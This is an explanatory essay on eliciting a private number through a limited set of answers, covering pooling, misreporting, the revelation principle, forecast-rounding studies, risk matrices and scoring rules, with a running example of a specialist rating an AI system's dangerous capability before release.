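# Learning a Real-Valued Quantity Through a Limited Set of Messages

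## Learning a private number from a short list of answers

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to choose questions, payments and rules when the people who answer know things that the questioner does not. In most of the theory, they can report everything they know, but in practice they often can't. For example, a company might want to know whether its new AI system can do some dangerous task, such as breaking into a hospital's network. A specialist has spent a month with the system and puts the probability that it can at 0.4. Her form has three boxes, "low", "medium" and "high", and the company wants to delay the release if the probability is above one half.

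In economists' standard terms, the company is the principal, because it writes the form and acts on the answer, and the specialist is the agent. Her private number is her type, written p if it is a probability and θ (theta) if it is a cost or a value. Her message space is the set of answers she can send, which here has k = 3 members. A cell is a set of types for which she sends the same message. If she ticks "medium" for anything between one third and two thirds, that interval is a cell, and the company cannot tell any two numbers inside it apart. Threshold reporting means dividing the range into intervals and naming the one that contains the true number.

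A protocol specifies who sends which messages, in what order and over how many rounds. A mechanism is a protocol plus the decisions and payments that follow from the messages. A crude example is to delay the release if she ticks "high" and pay her the same whatever she ticks. This mechanism is incentive compatible if she does best by reporting as the company intends, which depends on what she wants to happen to the release.

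### Why the boxes must pool different numbers

The specialist's probability can be any number between 0 and 1, so whatever rule she uses to choose among three boxes, at least one box must cover infinitely many probabilities. If each box covers an interval, the widest interval has length at least 1/3. With k boxes, the widest interval has length at least 1/k, a bound that shrinks as k grows but never reaches zero.

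Further rounds of questions also help only partly. T yes-or-no answers have 2^T possible outcomes, so seven answers can separate 128 cells, each narrower than one percentage point if they are equal. Mookherjee and Tsumagari (2008), in *Mechanism Design with Limited Communication*, allow any finite number of rounds and any finite set of messages in each, but an agent in their model still cannot convey a real-valued cost. Communication is limited because people need time to read and write messages, and production has a deadline.

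For most purposes, 128 cells are plenty for a single probability, but reducing private information to a single number is partly a convenience of the theory. Melumad, Mookherjee and Reichelstein (1997), in *Contract Complexity, Incentives, and the Value of Delegation*, concede that a more realistic model would give each agent private information with many dimensions, and they keep to one number because the analysis would otherwise become much harder. The specialist, for example, also knows which tests the system failed, how narrowly, and what she never got round to trying.

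Pooling does harm only when the principal would have acted differently on two numbers in the same cell. *Communication in Economic Mechanisms* (Segal 2006) gives an example where pooling is harmless. One object must go to whichever of two people values it more, and each value is 0, 1, 2 or 3. Reporting both values in full would take four bits (yes-or-no answers), two from each person, but two bits in total are enough. The first person says "low" for 0 or 1 and "high" for 2 or 3, and the second then names the recipient. If the second person hears "low", he takes the object unless his own value is 0. If he hears "high", he takes it only if his own value is 3. The object always goes to someone with the highest value, even though nobody else learns whether the first person's "high" meant 2 or 3.

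*Mechanism Design with Communication Constraints* (Mookherjee and Tsumagari, 2012) gives an example in which a principal can order zero, one or two units, worth 0, 38 and 50 in total. Two suppliers must work together on each unit. One has a unit cost of 0 or 10, with equal chances; the other has a unit cost of 0, 30 or 100, with chances of one quarter, one half and one quarter. If the principal knew both costs, the expected surplus would be 12. If each supplier can send only one yes-or-no message, and both send at the same time, the supplier with three possible costs has to give the same answer for two of them. It is best to combine 30 and 100. The principal then orders nothing when the cost is 30 or 100, even if the partner's cost is 0, because one unit would gain 8 at a cost of 30 but lose 62 at a cost of 100. Expected surplus falls to 10.

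The specialist's form has the same defect. Her "medium" cell runs from one third to two thirds, so the company's dividing line of one half falls in the middle of it. Two boxes divided at one half would serve this decision better than her three.

### Three kinds of private number

What can hold an agent to the truth depends on what the number is about.

Sometimes the private number is the agent's own cost or value. Suppose the company wants more testing, and only the specialist knows what an hour of her time is worth to her. Nobody will ever observe that figure, but it affects what she chooses. The company offers her 10 hours of work for $1,000 or 20 hours for $1,600. If her time is worth $50 an hour, she gains $500 from the short job and $600 from the long one, so she takes the long one. At $80 an hour, she gains $200 from the short job and nothing from the long one, so she takes the short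 one. Her choice between the two jobs shows whether her cost is above or below $60 an hour, and the company doesn't have to rely on what she says it is. Most of the theorems on limited messages concern numbers of this kind.

Sometimes the number is a belief about an event that everyone will later observe, such as whether the system completes the task in a test next month. If the specialist has no personal interest in the result, her choice from a menu of jobs would reveal nothing about her belief. The company can instead use a scoring rule, which is a payment that depends on both her report and the result. Neither result can prove that a report of 0.4 was wrong, but a scoring rule can make the honest report the one with the highest expected pay.

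The hardest case arises when one person knows a fact that another will act on, and no later event reveals the fact in time to base payment on it. For example, the company may never run the test, and the specialist may want an early release because she owns shares, or no release because she fears the system. Her answer is then cheap talk, meaning that she can tick any box without penalty, nobody can check her answer, and the company has not promised any payment or decision based on it. How much the company can learn depends on how closely her wishes match its own.

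The same 0.4 can fall under either of these last two cases. The company can reward her for this belief if it commits to running the test and paying according to the result, but otherwise it has only her word for the number.

### Three causes of failure

An honest and careful specialist can still leave the company ignorant because the report is too coarse, as the "medium" cell did above.

An agent may also gain by misreporting, even when the message space has a separate answer for every type. *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* (Myerson, 2007) gives an example with a seller who values an object at $0 or $80 and a buyer who values it at $100 or $20, with each value equally likely. Each trader has two possible answers, one for each value. A mediator asks both for their values and, whenever the buyer's is higher, sets a price halfway between them. A seller who truthfully reports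 $0 sells for $10 or $50, an average of $30. If he claims $80 instead, he sells only to the high-value buyer, but at $90, so his average is $45. He therefore does better by lying, and allowing more answers would not change that.

Myerson's solution sets the price at $20 when a $0 seller meets a $20 buyer and at $80 when an $80 seller meets a $100 buyer, and in both cases the mediator lets the trade go ahead only five times in six. The $0 seller now makes an average of $33.33 whether he lies or not, so he has no reason to lie. The drawback is a one-in-twelve chance that a mutually beneficial trade fails to happen.

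The remaining cause is effort. A full report can be too long. Segal mentions auctions in which bidders can bid on any combination of items, so each bidder would have to state a value for every combination. The number of combinations doubles with each item, and twenty items already make more than a million. Agents may also need effort to learn their own type, and Segal lists the "evaluation costs" of learning one's own preferences as a separate obstacle. For the specialist, getting from "somewhere around 0.4" to "0.43" might take another week of tests. If she gains nothing from that week, she will skip the tests and make up the second digit on a form with a hundred boxes. This problem doesn't arise in Mookherjee and Tsumagari's 2008 model, because reading and writing messages is no burden to the agents themselves and each agent knows his own cost from the start.

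The company sees the same tick in the same box whichever cause is at work, so the cause is hard to diagnose. A remedy for one cause can also worsen another. Adding more boxes reduces coarseness, but it does nothing about a reporter who wants to mislead, and it demands more work from one who was already cutting corners.

### The revelation principle, and why it favours the centre

For most of its history, mechanism design dealt only with misreporting, because the revelation principle made the other two problems easy to ignore. Under this principle, a central mechanism with truthful full reports does as well as any other if messages are free and unlimited and the principal can commit.

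*Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' survey for that year's economics prize, gives the proof roughly as follows. In an equilibrium of any mechanism (where nobody gains by changing their own behaviour alone), an agent of type t sends some message m(t), which may be a lie. The principal can instead ask each agent for her type and promise that anyone who reports t′ will get whatever m(t′) would have brought under the old rules. An agent of type t who falsely reports t′ then gets what she could have had before by sending m(t′), which she turned down in favour of m(t). So she reports truthfully, and every outcome is the same as before.

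With the two testing jobs, the company can let the specialist pick a job, or it can ask for her hourly cost after promising to assign the long job if the cost is below $60 and the short job otherwise. She has no reason to lie, because the promised assignment is the one she would have picked herself. More generally, a centre that has an agent's private knowledge can order whatever the agent would have done with it. Melumad and colleagues call the principle "an impediment to the theory of organization design" because, under its premises, centralisation is never worse than delegation, and economists using it cannot explain why so many firms delegate decisions.

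Those premises are demanding. The principal must keep its promises. A specialist who admits she would work for $50 an hour needs to know that the company won't then offer her exactly $50. Reports may also have to stay confidential. In Myerson's repaired bargain, a seller who values the item at $0 and has overheard the buyer report a value of $100 makes $50 by being honest and about $67 on average by lying, so the arrangement fails. Even when the premises hold, the principle guarantees only that honesty is an equilibrium, and the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes that there may also be worse ones.

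The premise about messages matters most here. Suppose the company replaces the two jobs with a schedule that pays 100q − q² dollars for q hours of work, and lets the specialist choose q. If her hourly cost is θ, she keeps 100q − q² − θq, which is largest at q = (100 − θ)/2. She works 25 hours if her cost is $50 an hour, 24.5 if it is $51, and a different number for every other cost. A central mechanism could copy this if she reported θ exactly, but with three boxes the company can order only three different amounts of work. Letting her choose makes her hours depend on differences in cost that are too small for her to report. This benefit is known as the flexibility gain.

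The example works only if the company can write down pay for every possible number of hours. Melumad and colleagues observe that if the contract can list only a few cases and there is a single agent, picking from the list is nearly equivalent to ticking a box.

Discretion also creates a control loss, the harm done when a party uses it for its own ends. For example, a specialist who sets her own hours may set them to suit herself. The argument so far does not establish whether this loss outweighs the benefit of discretion. Mookherjee and Tsumagari (2014), in *Mechanism Design with Communication Constraints*, prove for one class of production problems that leaving output decisions to the agents is strictly better. The survey *Can the Theory of Incentives Explain Decentralization?* finds, within a single model, that renegotiation, collusion and limits on communication are each sufficient to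 make decentralisation optimal.

### Where the question came from

The question arose from a debate among economists between the wars over whether a socialist planning board could replace markets. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) objected that much useful knowledge concerns particular times and places, such as an idle machine, a half-empty ship, or a surplus stock that could cover an interruption in supply. A board would receive this knowledge as statistics, which group together items that differ in location and quality, so the groups are effectively cells. He concluded that the "man on the spot" must make the decisions, and that prices give him the little information he needs from elsewhere. When tin becomes scarce, its users need to know that it costs more, but not why.

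Hayek compared the price system with central planning but had no general way to rank other arrangements. Leonid Hurwicz supplied the framework in 1960, when he defined a mechanism as a system of messages with a preset rule that assigns an outcome to every collection of messages. Hurwicz, and later Kenneth Mount and Stanley Reiter in 1974, measured how much communication a good allocation needs. Segal summarises the main finding, which is that in economies with convex preferences (roughly, where people like mixtures at least as well as extremes), competitive prices verify that an allocation is efficient with the fewest real numbers of any continuous scheme. This supports Hayek, but the result concerns checking an allocation, which can be easier than finding one. It also measures communication in real numbers, and a single real number can carry more information than a choice from any finite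 list of answers.

In a 1972 book, Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner presented a theory of teams, whose members share one goal but hold different information. When communication is limited, such a team usually does better with local decisions, because members gain the flexibility to act on what they know and their shared goal means that delegating causes no loss of control. The same year, Hurwicz brought incentives into the theory by introducing incentive compatibility. The revelation principle followed within the decade, and limits on messages largely dropped out of the theory.

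Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont brought the study of incentives and limited communication together. In *Incentive theory with data compression* (1986), they remarked that the questions modern theory had answered were far from the informational difficulties that concerned early writers. They also published a companion chapter on centralisation and the exchange of information, *Alternative Limited Communication Systems* (1986), followed by *Limited Communication and Incentive-Compatibility* (1987). Mookherjee and Tsumagari (2012) place this work at the start of a line of research on optimal incentives with restricted message spaces. Most of that research allowed only one round of messages to keep the analysis tractable, although economists already knew that people limited to a few words convey more when they can reply to one another.

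## What coarse but honest reports lose

Even when the specialist honestly ticks the box that contains her true number, the company loses some information. How much it loses depends on the number of boxes and where their boundaries are, but what the company does with the answer often matters more.

### The error left by k boxes

Suppose that before the specialist reports, the company considers every probability between 0 and 1 equally likely. The form divides this range into k equal cells, each of width w = 1/k. When she ticks a box, the company's best guess is the middle of that cell, and her true number is equally likely to lie anywhere within w/2 of it. The mean squared error is the integral of x² from −w/2 to w/2, divided by w, which equals w²/12, or 1/(12k²).

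| Boxes (k) | Mean squared error | Typical error (its square root) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/12 ≈ 0.0833 | 0.289 |
| 2 | 1/48 ≈ 0.0208 | 0.144 |
| 5 | 1/300 ≈ 0.0033 | 0.058 |
| 10 | 1/1,200 ≈ 0.0008 | 0.029 |

The company learns nothing from a form with one box, so the top row shows the error without any report. A form with two boxes removes three quarters of that error, and a form with ten removes 99%.

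Equal cells are best here only because every number is equally likely. If dangerous capabilities are rare, most of the specialist's probabilities will be low, and the form should have narrower cells at the low end. Stuart Lloyd and Joel Max, working independently on converting continuous signals into digital ones, found two conditions the best cells must meet. Each boundary must lie midway between the estimates on either side, since otherwise some numbers near the boundary would be closer to the neighbouring cell's estimate than to their own. Each estimate must also be the mean of the numbers in its cell, because the mean gives the smallest average squared error.

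A designer can find such cells by applying the conditions in turn. Suppose the form has two boxes and low probabilities are more common, with a density that falls in a straight line from 2 at p = 0 to zero at p = 1. If the boundary starts at 0.5, the cell means are 0.22 and 0.67. The designer moves the boundary to their midpoint, 0.44, recalculates the means and repeats. The boundary settles at 0.38, with estimates of 0.18 and 0.59. The mean squared error is then 0.0155, down from 0.0185 with the boundary at 0.5. For some other distributions, this procedure can stop at a division that no small change improves, even though a very different one would be better.

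The error shrinks much more slowly as messages are added when the specialist has several things to report. Suppose she knows d separate numbers, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and has k messages to cover all of them. Cutting each number's range into m equal intervals makes m^d cells, so k messages allow only m = k^(1/d) intervals per number. The mean squared error for each number is then 1/(12m²) = k^(−2/d)/12. Other cell shapes can reduce the constant but not change the exponent, because the k cells must fill the same space. Their average volume is therefore 1/k, and a cell of that volume must be at least of order k^(−1/d) across.

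Halving the typical error takes twice as many messages for one number, but 64 times as many for six. Sixty-four messages can give a single probability to within one percentage point, but spread over six numbers, they can only place each one in the upper or lower half of its range. A form with six questions and ten boxes per question needs only sixty boxes to allow a million different sets of answers, so providing enough messages is easier than knowing which six questions to ask.

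### When one bit is enough

Often the company doesn't need an accurate number. Suppose delaying the release costs $5 million, and releasing a system that can break into a hospital's network costs $10 million. If p is the specialist's probability that the system can do this, the expected cost of releasing is $10 million × p, so delay is better whenever p is above one half. The company can ask her whether p is above one half and make the same decision as if she had reported it to ten decimal places. With more options, if each one's expected cost is a straight-line function of p, each is best over at most one interval, so a company with three options needs at most three boxes.

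This works only if the company knows the threshold when it writes the question. Suppose the specialist answers "no" and moves on to another job, and then a customer relaxes a deadline, so that delay costs only $3 million. The threshold is now 0.3, but the company knows only that p lies between 0 and 0.5. If every value in that range is equally likely, the average is 0.25, so the company releases the system. But the specialist's actual figure was 0.4, so the expected harm from release is $4 million, which is $1 million more than the cost of delay. A form with boundaries at both 0.3 and 0.5 would have prevented this mistake. In general, n possible thresholds require n + 1 boxes, and if the threshold could be any value, no form with a finite number of boxes is completely safe.

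One bit is also too little when the decision is how much to do. Suppose the company will release the system anyway and must choose how many extra security staff to hire. The ideal number is 100p, and the company loses $100 times the square of the gap between the number it hires and the ideal. Its average loss is then $1 million times the mean squared error in the table above, or $83,333 with no report (one box), $20,833 with two boxes, $3,333 with five and $833 with ten. Going from one box to two saves $62,500, while going from nine to ten saves about $195. Adding the tenth box is a bad idea if the extra effort it requires from the specialist is worth more than that.

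The company may also have to combine the specialist's answer with other evidence. Suppose she answers "no" when asked whether her probability is above one half, and another team then produces evidence that is three times as likely if the system can do the task as if it can't. By Bayes' rule, this triples the odds. If her probability was 0.4, the odds go from 2:3 to 2:1 and the probability rises to 0.67, so the company should delay. If it was 0.1, the odds go from 1:9 to 1:3 and the probability rises only to 0.25, so the company should release. The company can't tell these cases apart, because she would have answered "no" in both. In effect, the new evidence lowers the threshold on her original probability from 0.5 to 0.25. If that evidence is itself a short report from a second specialist, the company has to design the two forms together.

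### Probability words and rare disasters

In many organisations the messages are words. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) recounts how the US Joint Chiefs of Staff assessed the plan for the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. Among themselves they put the chance of success at about 30%, but their report to President Kennedy said that the plan had "a fair chance of success", which he took to mean favourable odds. The phrase was coarse, and the Joint Chiefs and Kennedy also understood it to cover different ranges of probability.

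US intelligence agencies now have official lists that set the range of probabilities each term covers. One list divides the full range into seven equal parts, with "remote" covering 0 to 14%. Another, which the Director of National Intelligence issued in 2015, defines "remote" as 1 to 5%, which strictly leaves no term for probabilities below 1%.

Suppose an accident would cost $1 billion. The expected harm is $1 million if its probability is 1 in 1,000, and $10,000 if its probability is 1 in 100,000. A $100,000 safeguard that removes the risk entirely is worth buying only at the higher probability. Both probabilities are "remote" on the seven-part list. A reader who assumes the middle of that cell, about 7.1%, will calculate an expected harm of $71 million.

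Mean squared error is a poor measure of this kind of mistake. The two probabilities differ by less than 0.001, so confusing them adds less than a millionth to the squared error, although the expected harm differs a hundredfold. For rare disasters, the boxes should limit the ratio between the company's estimate and the true number. If the boundaries lie at 1 in 10, 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and so on, and the company uses the geometric middle of each box, its estimate is within a factor of about 3.2 of any true number the boxes cover. Britain's National Risk Register has used a scale of this type, with each category covering probabilities five times as high as the one below.

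### How much detail do forecasts contain?

Finer boxes help only if people's numbers contain information at that level of detail. Friedman, Baker and colleagues tested this with 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, which took part in tournaments run by a US intelligence research agency between 2011 and 2015. The forecasts came from 1,832 people and covered 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date. Participants gave their forecasts as percentages, on average 76 days before the question closed.

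The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 60% scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't. They then rounded every forecast to the middle of its bin and scored it again. They used two bins to represent phrases such as "we judge", which imply only that something is probably true, three for low, moderate and high confidence, and seven for the official word lists. Forecasts on the same question are not independent, so the researchers averaged the scores within each question and compared the question averages.

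| Group | Original score | Seven bins (2015 list) | Seven equal bins | Three bins | Two bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 0.153 | +0.7% | +1.9% | +11.8% | +31.4% |
| Untrained individuals | 0.189 | +0.5% | +0.5% | +5.9% | +15.0% |
| Trained groups | 0.136 | +0.8% | +3.3% | +17.8% | +48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | +6.1% | +40.4% | +236.1% | +562.0% |

The percentages are average increases in the Brier score, so they measure how much worse the forecasts became. Superforecasters were the top 2% of performers in each year.

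The formula for k equal cells roughly predicts what happened to the untrained individuals. Suppose a forecaster is calibrated, meaning that events she gives a 30% chance happen 30% of the time. Her expected Brier score for a forecast of p is p(1 − p), and changing the forecast from p to x adds (x − p)². If her forecasts are spread evenly from 0 to 1, her average score is 1/6, and rounding each forecast to the midpoint of one of two equal bins adds 1/48, or 12.5%. Three bins add 5.6% and seven add 1.0%.

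Superforecasters probably lost so much more because they could often correctly give forecasts near 0 or 1. A calibrated forecast of 98% has an expected score of 0.0196. Rounding it to 75% adds 0.0529, which nearly quadruples the score. The 562% increase is therefore large in large part because the original scores were small. A minority of questions also raised the figure, as the median increase was 142%.

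The losses at different points on the scale fit this explanation. With seven equal bins, superforecasters' scores worsened by an average of 86% for forecasts in the outermost bins, but by only 2% in the middle bin. Across all forecasters, the average loss was between 1% and 4% in every bin. Their median score in the outermost bins improved by 0.5%, and by 7.5% under a logarithmic rule, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. This is apparently because many ordinary forecasters' extreme forecasts were too extreme.

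Friedman and colleagues also looked for the smallest number of bins that did no detectable harm. This number averaged 6.1 across questions and exceeded seven for 42% of them, but a question's region and topic barely predicted it. The differences between people were larger. The average superforecaster could use 11.3 bins, while the paper's regressions imply fewer than four for a non-superforecaster of average age and accuracy. People who were more accurate, answered more questions, had received an hour of training or worked in teams could use more bins. Education, numeracy and cognitive style made no detectable difference. Some of the effect of answering more questions is a statistical artefact, since a larger sample makes smaller losses detectable.

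Most people's reports therefore lose very little when sorted into seven boxes, but quite a lot when sorted into two or three. An organisation that doesn't yet know who its best forecasters are still has a good reason to collect numbers, because the best forecasters' reports lose the most when the boxes are coarse.

Having more than about ten boxes gains little, at least away from the extremes. In *Rounding behaviour of professional macro-forecasters* (2021), Clements studied American economists' estimates of the probability that GDP would fall. More than half of their estimates for the current quarter were multiples of ten. Those who rounded more were less accurate, but his simulations suggest that rounding itself had only a minor effect. The link may exist because weaker forecasters round more. For a calibrated forecaster, rounding to the nearest ten percentage points adds at most 0.0025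 to the expected Brier score.

### Is rounding a fair test?

Rounding is an awkward way to measure precision. It sometimes moves a forecast closer to the outcome by luck, so the score for a small set of forecasts can jump up and down as the bins widen. Equal bins also put 96% and 99.99999% close together, although the event is 400,000 times less likely not to happen under the second forecast.

A more serious objection is that coarse rounding pulls the most extreme forecasts back towards 50%, which helps anyone whose extreme forecasts are overconfident. Suppose that when a forecaster says 90% the event happens 60% of the time, and when she says 80% it happens 55% of the time. Her higher forecasts do mark likelier events, yet rounding both numbers to 75% improves her score because it brings each closer to the truth. From that improvement, we would wrongly conclude that her extra detail was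 worthless. The test may therefore underestimate the number of useful bins for overconfident forecasters.

An alternative is to convert each forecast to log-odds (the logarithm of the probability divided by one minus the probability), add random noise, and see how much noise makes the scores noticeably worse. This accounts better for differences near 0 and 1, but it requires far more computation, and the result still depends on the scoring rule and on how large a loss counts as noticeable.

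Neither method deals with the fact that everyone in the tournaments gave percentages. People who have to choose among seven words might think differently from people who type a number that someone else later rounds.

### Do precise numbers mislead?

To find out, researchers have to randomly assign people to answer in words or numbers. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, did this with 407 national security officials on advanced military courses and about 3,000 people recruited online. In one experiment, 208 of the officials estimated the chances that various statements were true, such as that Russia's economy grew in 2014, some using percentages and others the seven words. To compare the two fairly, the researchers replaced every answer, whether a word or a percentage, with the average percentage given in the same bin on that question.

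The officials who used percentages scored 14% worse than those who used words. Their answers were also more extreme, averaging 26 percentage points from 50%, against 19 for those who used words. One possible reason is that someone who is nearly sure starts at 100% and comes down only to 95%, whereas the phrase "very likely" allows for more doubt. The weakest forecasters accounted for most of the difference in scores, which fell to 5% without the bottom quarter and was not statistically significant among the better half. Some of the difference may also come from how the words were converted to numbers, since people may use "remote" only for very small chances, regardless of its official definition. Three other ways of converting the words gave smaller gaps of 6%, 8% and 11%.

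A later and larger survey gives less reason to think that using words instead of numbers reduces overconfidence. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) collected 63,130 assessments by 1,894 officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners, and found similar biases whether the officials answered in words or in numbers. Statements they considered 90% likely were true only 58% of the time, and 96% of the officials would have done better if they had been less certain in every answer.

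For people this overconfident, a coarse form can be an improvement, because a company that reads "90%" as 75% is wrong by 17 percentage points instead of 32. A company with a record of their past answers can do better still by collecting the number and reading "90%" as 58%, which also keeps any real difference between their 90s and their 80s. Training may help too, as two minutes of it significantly reduced overconfidence in Friedman's study. However, these were quick survey answers, and considered work may be different. Friedman cites an analysis of 1,514 Canadian intelligence forecasts that found them underconfident.

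Agencies have also worried that numbers make a guess look more rigorous than it is, and that decision makers will then take risks based on it. A US intelligence estimate in 2007 avoided numbers on the grounds that they "would imply more rigor than we intend". In the other experiment from 2017, officials read about a proposed hostage rescue, drone strike or aid mission and rated their support on a seven-point scale. Numbers did not make them more willing to act. Among the 208 officials, support did not differ significantly overall between words and numbers. Among 199 officials on another course, who saw only the hostage rescue, average support for the rescue was 5.33 with words and 4.52 with numbers, while support for waiting for more information was 3.14 with words and 4.11 with numbers.

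Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that more caution isn't necessarily better judgement, but the hostage case shows why numbers might lead to a different decision. One version gave a 65% chance that the hostages were at the suspected site and an 80% chance of rescuing them if they were, so the overall chance of success was 52%. The version with words described these chances as "likely" and "very likely". On the seven-part list, their product could be anywhere from about 41% to 60%, so readers could not tell whether the mission was more likely to succeed or fail.

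### Risk matrices

Many organisations rate each risk coarsely for probability and severity, then look up the result in a coloured grid called a risk matrix. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, notes that people use these grids in areas ranging from terrorism to highway construction, although little rigorous research has tested whether they improve decisions. His criticism applies even when everyone fills them in honestly.

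Suppose both scales run from 0 to 1 and the grid cuts each at 0.5. A risk is rated high if both answers are in the upper half, medium if one is, and low if neither is. A risk with a probability of 0.55 and a severity of 0.55 is rated high, and the product of the two is 0.30. A risk with a probability of 0.45 and a severity of 0.95 is rated only medium, although its product is 0.43. If the company can deal with only one of them and follows the grid, it will choose the risk with the smaller product.

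Moving the boundaries doesn't solve the problem, because risks of equal size lie on a downward-sloping curve where probability times severity is constant. The cells have horizontal and vertical edges, so these curves must cut through them. If risks are spread evenly over the two-by-two grid, only one pair in eight combines a high risk with a low one, the only combination certain to be ordered correctly. Julian Talbot, in a reply to Cox, quotes Cox's estimate that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs.

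Cox also asked what a sensible grid could look like. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) sets out his three requirements:

- Every risk in the top category (red) must be larger than every risk in the bottom one (green).
- A small increase in probability and severity must not take a risk straight from green to red.
- Equal risks should get the same colour, at least in the red and green categories.

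For a three-by-three grid with three colours, only one scheme meets all three requirements. The top right cell is red, the whole left column and bottom row are green, and the rest is yellow. Every risk in the lowest probability band is therefore green, however severe it is. If the grid cuts each scale into thirds, a risk with probability 0.33 and severity 1 is green, with a product of 0.33. A risk with probability and severity both at 0.34 is yellow, though its product is only 0.12.

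The worst case arises when more probable risks are less severe. Suppose that probability and severity always add up to 0.75, and that the grid again cuts both scales at 0.5. A risk with a probability of 0.6 and a severity of 0.15 is medium, with a product of 0.09. A risk with a probability of 0.4 and a severity of 0.35 is low, with a product of 0.14. Every medium risk on this line is smaller than every low one, so the company would do better by choosing at random. Eight to Late notes that such patterns are common because many situations combine frequent small problems with rare large ones. Six years after Cox's article, *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* found little sign that the public health literature had responded to this warning.

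Numbering the categories can make matters worse. Wolters Kluwer, a professional information company, criticises an example risk matrix from the UK Civil Aviation Authority that appears to multiply category numbers. These numbers give only an order, so a result twice as large doesn't mean that the risk is twice as great. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, discusses 24 problems of this and other kinds and recommends abandoning the matrices for fully quantitative methods.

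The case for keeping risk matrices is mostly practical. Julian Talbot (2018) argues that they present complicated information concisely and can produce timely results in a well-run workshop, though he accepts that they can mislead when inexperienced or biased people use them. He also objects that the only table of consequences in Cox's article defines its categories badly. Better definitions would help two people put the same risk in the same cell, but they would not change the order of the two risks in the opening example.

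A stronger defence is that people often lack the data for anything finer. *A review of qualitative risk assessment in animal health* warns that adding categories can reduce confidence in the final estimate when data are scarce, and concludes that using a grid consistently and transparently matters more than which grid is used. How often a grid misorders risks also depends on the risks. If more probable risks are always more severe too, the grid never rates a larger risk below a smaller one.

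When one person knows both the probability and the severity, it is often simpler to ask her directly about their product. If the company wants to act on any risk whose product is above 0.35, it can ask her whether each risk passes that threshold. Her answers take one bit per risk and are right for both risks in the opening example, while the matrix takes two bits per risk and ranks them in the wrong order. A matrix makes more sense when one person knows the probability and another knows the severity, because neither could answer the question alone.

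## Paying for honest answers to multiple-choice questions

Next month the company will test whether its system can break into a copy of a hospital's network, and wants the specialist's opinion now. Suppose she doesn't care how the test turns out, and the company can base her pay on both the box she ticks and the result. Her form now has four boxes: "below 1%", "1% to 10%", "10% to 50%" and "above 50%".

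Treating each box as its midpoint and paying her $1 minus the Brier score of that midpoint can reward a false answer. Her expected pay is highest when she ticks the box whose midpoint is closest to her own probability. If that probability is 15%, the closest midpoint is 5.5%, not 30%, so she does best by ticking "1% to 10%", even though the true answer is "10% to 50%". In effect, the scheme moves the boundaries from 1%, 10% and 50% to 3%, 17.75% and 52.5%, the points halfway between neighbouring midpoints.

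### Building the payment from simple bets

The company can keep the boundaries where it wants them by attaching a bet to each one. The bet for a boundary at t pays her 1 − t dollars if the system succeeds and costs her t dollars if it fails. If her probability of success is p, the bet is worth p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t = p − t to her on average, so she wants it exactly when p is above t. Ticking a box means taking the bet for every boundary below that box.

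| Box | Pay if the system succeeds | Pay if it fails | Average pay at p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1% to 10% | 0.99 | −0.01 | 0.29 |
| 10% to 50% | 1.89 | −0.11 | 0.49 |
| Above 50% | 2.39 | −0.61 | 0.29 |

At p = 0.3, the bets at 0.01 and 0.1 are worth 0.29 and 0.20, so the correct box earns 0.49. The box below it leaves out the bet worth 0.20, and the box above it adds a bet worth −0.20, so each earns 0.29.

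The company can add 61 cents to every payment so that she never loses money. This doesn't change which box is best. It can also multiply the stake on any bet by a positive number. If the decision depends mostly on whether p is above one half, the company might raise the stake on that bet to $1,000 and leave the others at $1.

These are the only payments that work for a yes-or-no event. The difference in expected pay between two neighbouring boxes is a straight-line function of p. It must be zero at the threshold and favour the upper box above it, so it must be a multiple of the bet. The company can otherwise only add sums that depend on the result and not on her answer.

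If the company offers an equal, tiny bet at every threshold from 0 to 1, she has to report an exact number. Adding up all the bets below a report of r and doubling the total gives 2r − r² if the system succeeds and −r² if it fails. This is the Brier score with its sign reversed, plus $1 if the system succeeds, whatever she reports.

Follow-up questions can reward lying. Suppose the company first offers a bet at 0.5, then one at 0.75 if the specialist accepts or one at 0.25 if she declines. A specialist with p = 0.55 who answers honestly accepts the first bet, gaining 0.05, and declines the second. If she falsely declines the first bet, she can accept the bet at 0.25, which is worth 0.30. The company can prevent this by paying her as if she had ticked her final interval on a form with all three thresholds. She then earns 0.35 by answering honestly and 0.30 by lying.

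### Which questions allow honest payments

Many events have more than two possible outcomes. *Power Diagram Detection with Applications to Information Elicitation* (Borgwardt and Frongillo, 2017) uses the example of tomorrow's weather, which may be sun, rain or snow. A forecaster's belief is then a set of three probabilities that add up to 1. We can draw it as a point in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one outcome. A multiple-choice question divides this triangle into cells. We can learn which outcome she thinks most likely by paying her $1 if the outcome she names occurs, because her expected pay in dollars is the probability she gives that outcome.

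In 2009, Nicolas Lambert and Yoav Shoham worked out which ways of dividing beliefs among answers allow payments that make the correct answer the best one to give. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (Frongillo and Kash, 2012) extends the result beyond probabilities. Such payments exist exactly when the cells, the sets of beliefs assigned to each answer, form a power diagram. A power diagram gives each answer a point (called a site) and a number (called a weight), and assigns each belief to the answer with the smallest squared distance to its site minus its weight. If all the weights are equal, each belief goes to the nearest site. Raising one site's weight enlarges its cell.

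The faulty scheme at the start of this section was also a power diagram, with the midpoints as sites and equal weights. It rewarded people for honestly reporting which cell their estimate fell in, but its cells didn't match the ranges on the boxes. The company could fix this by adding bonuses of about 0.2, 4.0 and 6.2 cents to the second, third and fourth boxes. The bonuses act as weights and move the boundaries back to 1%, 10% and 50%.

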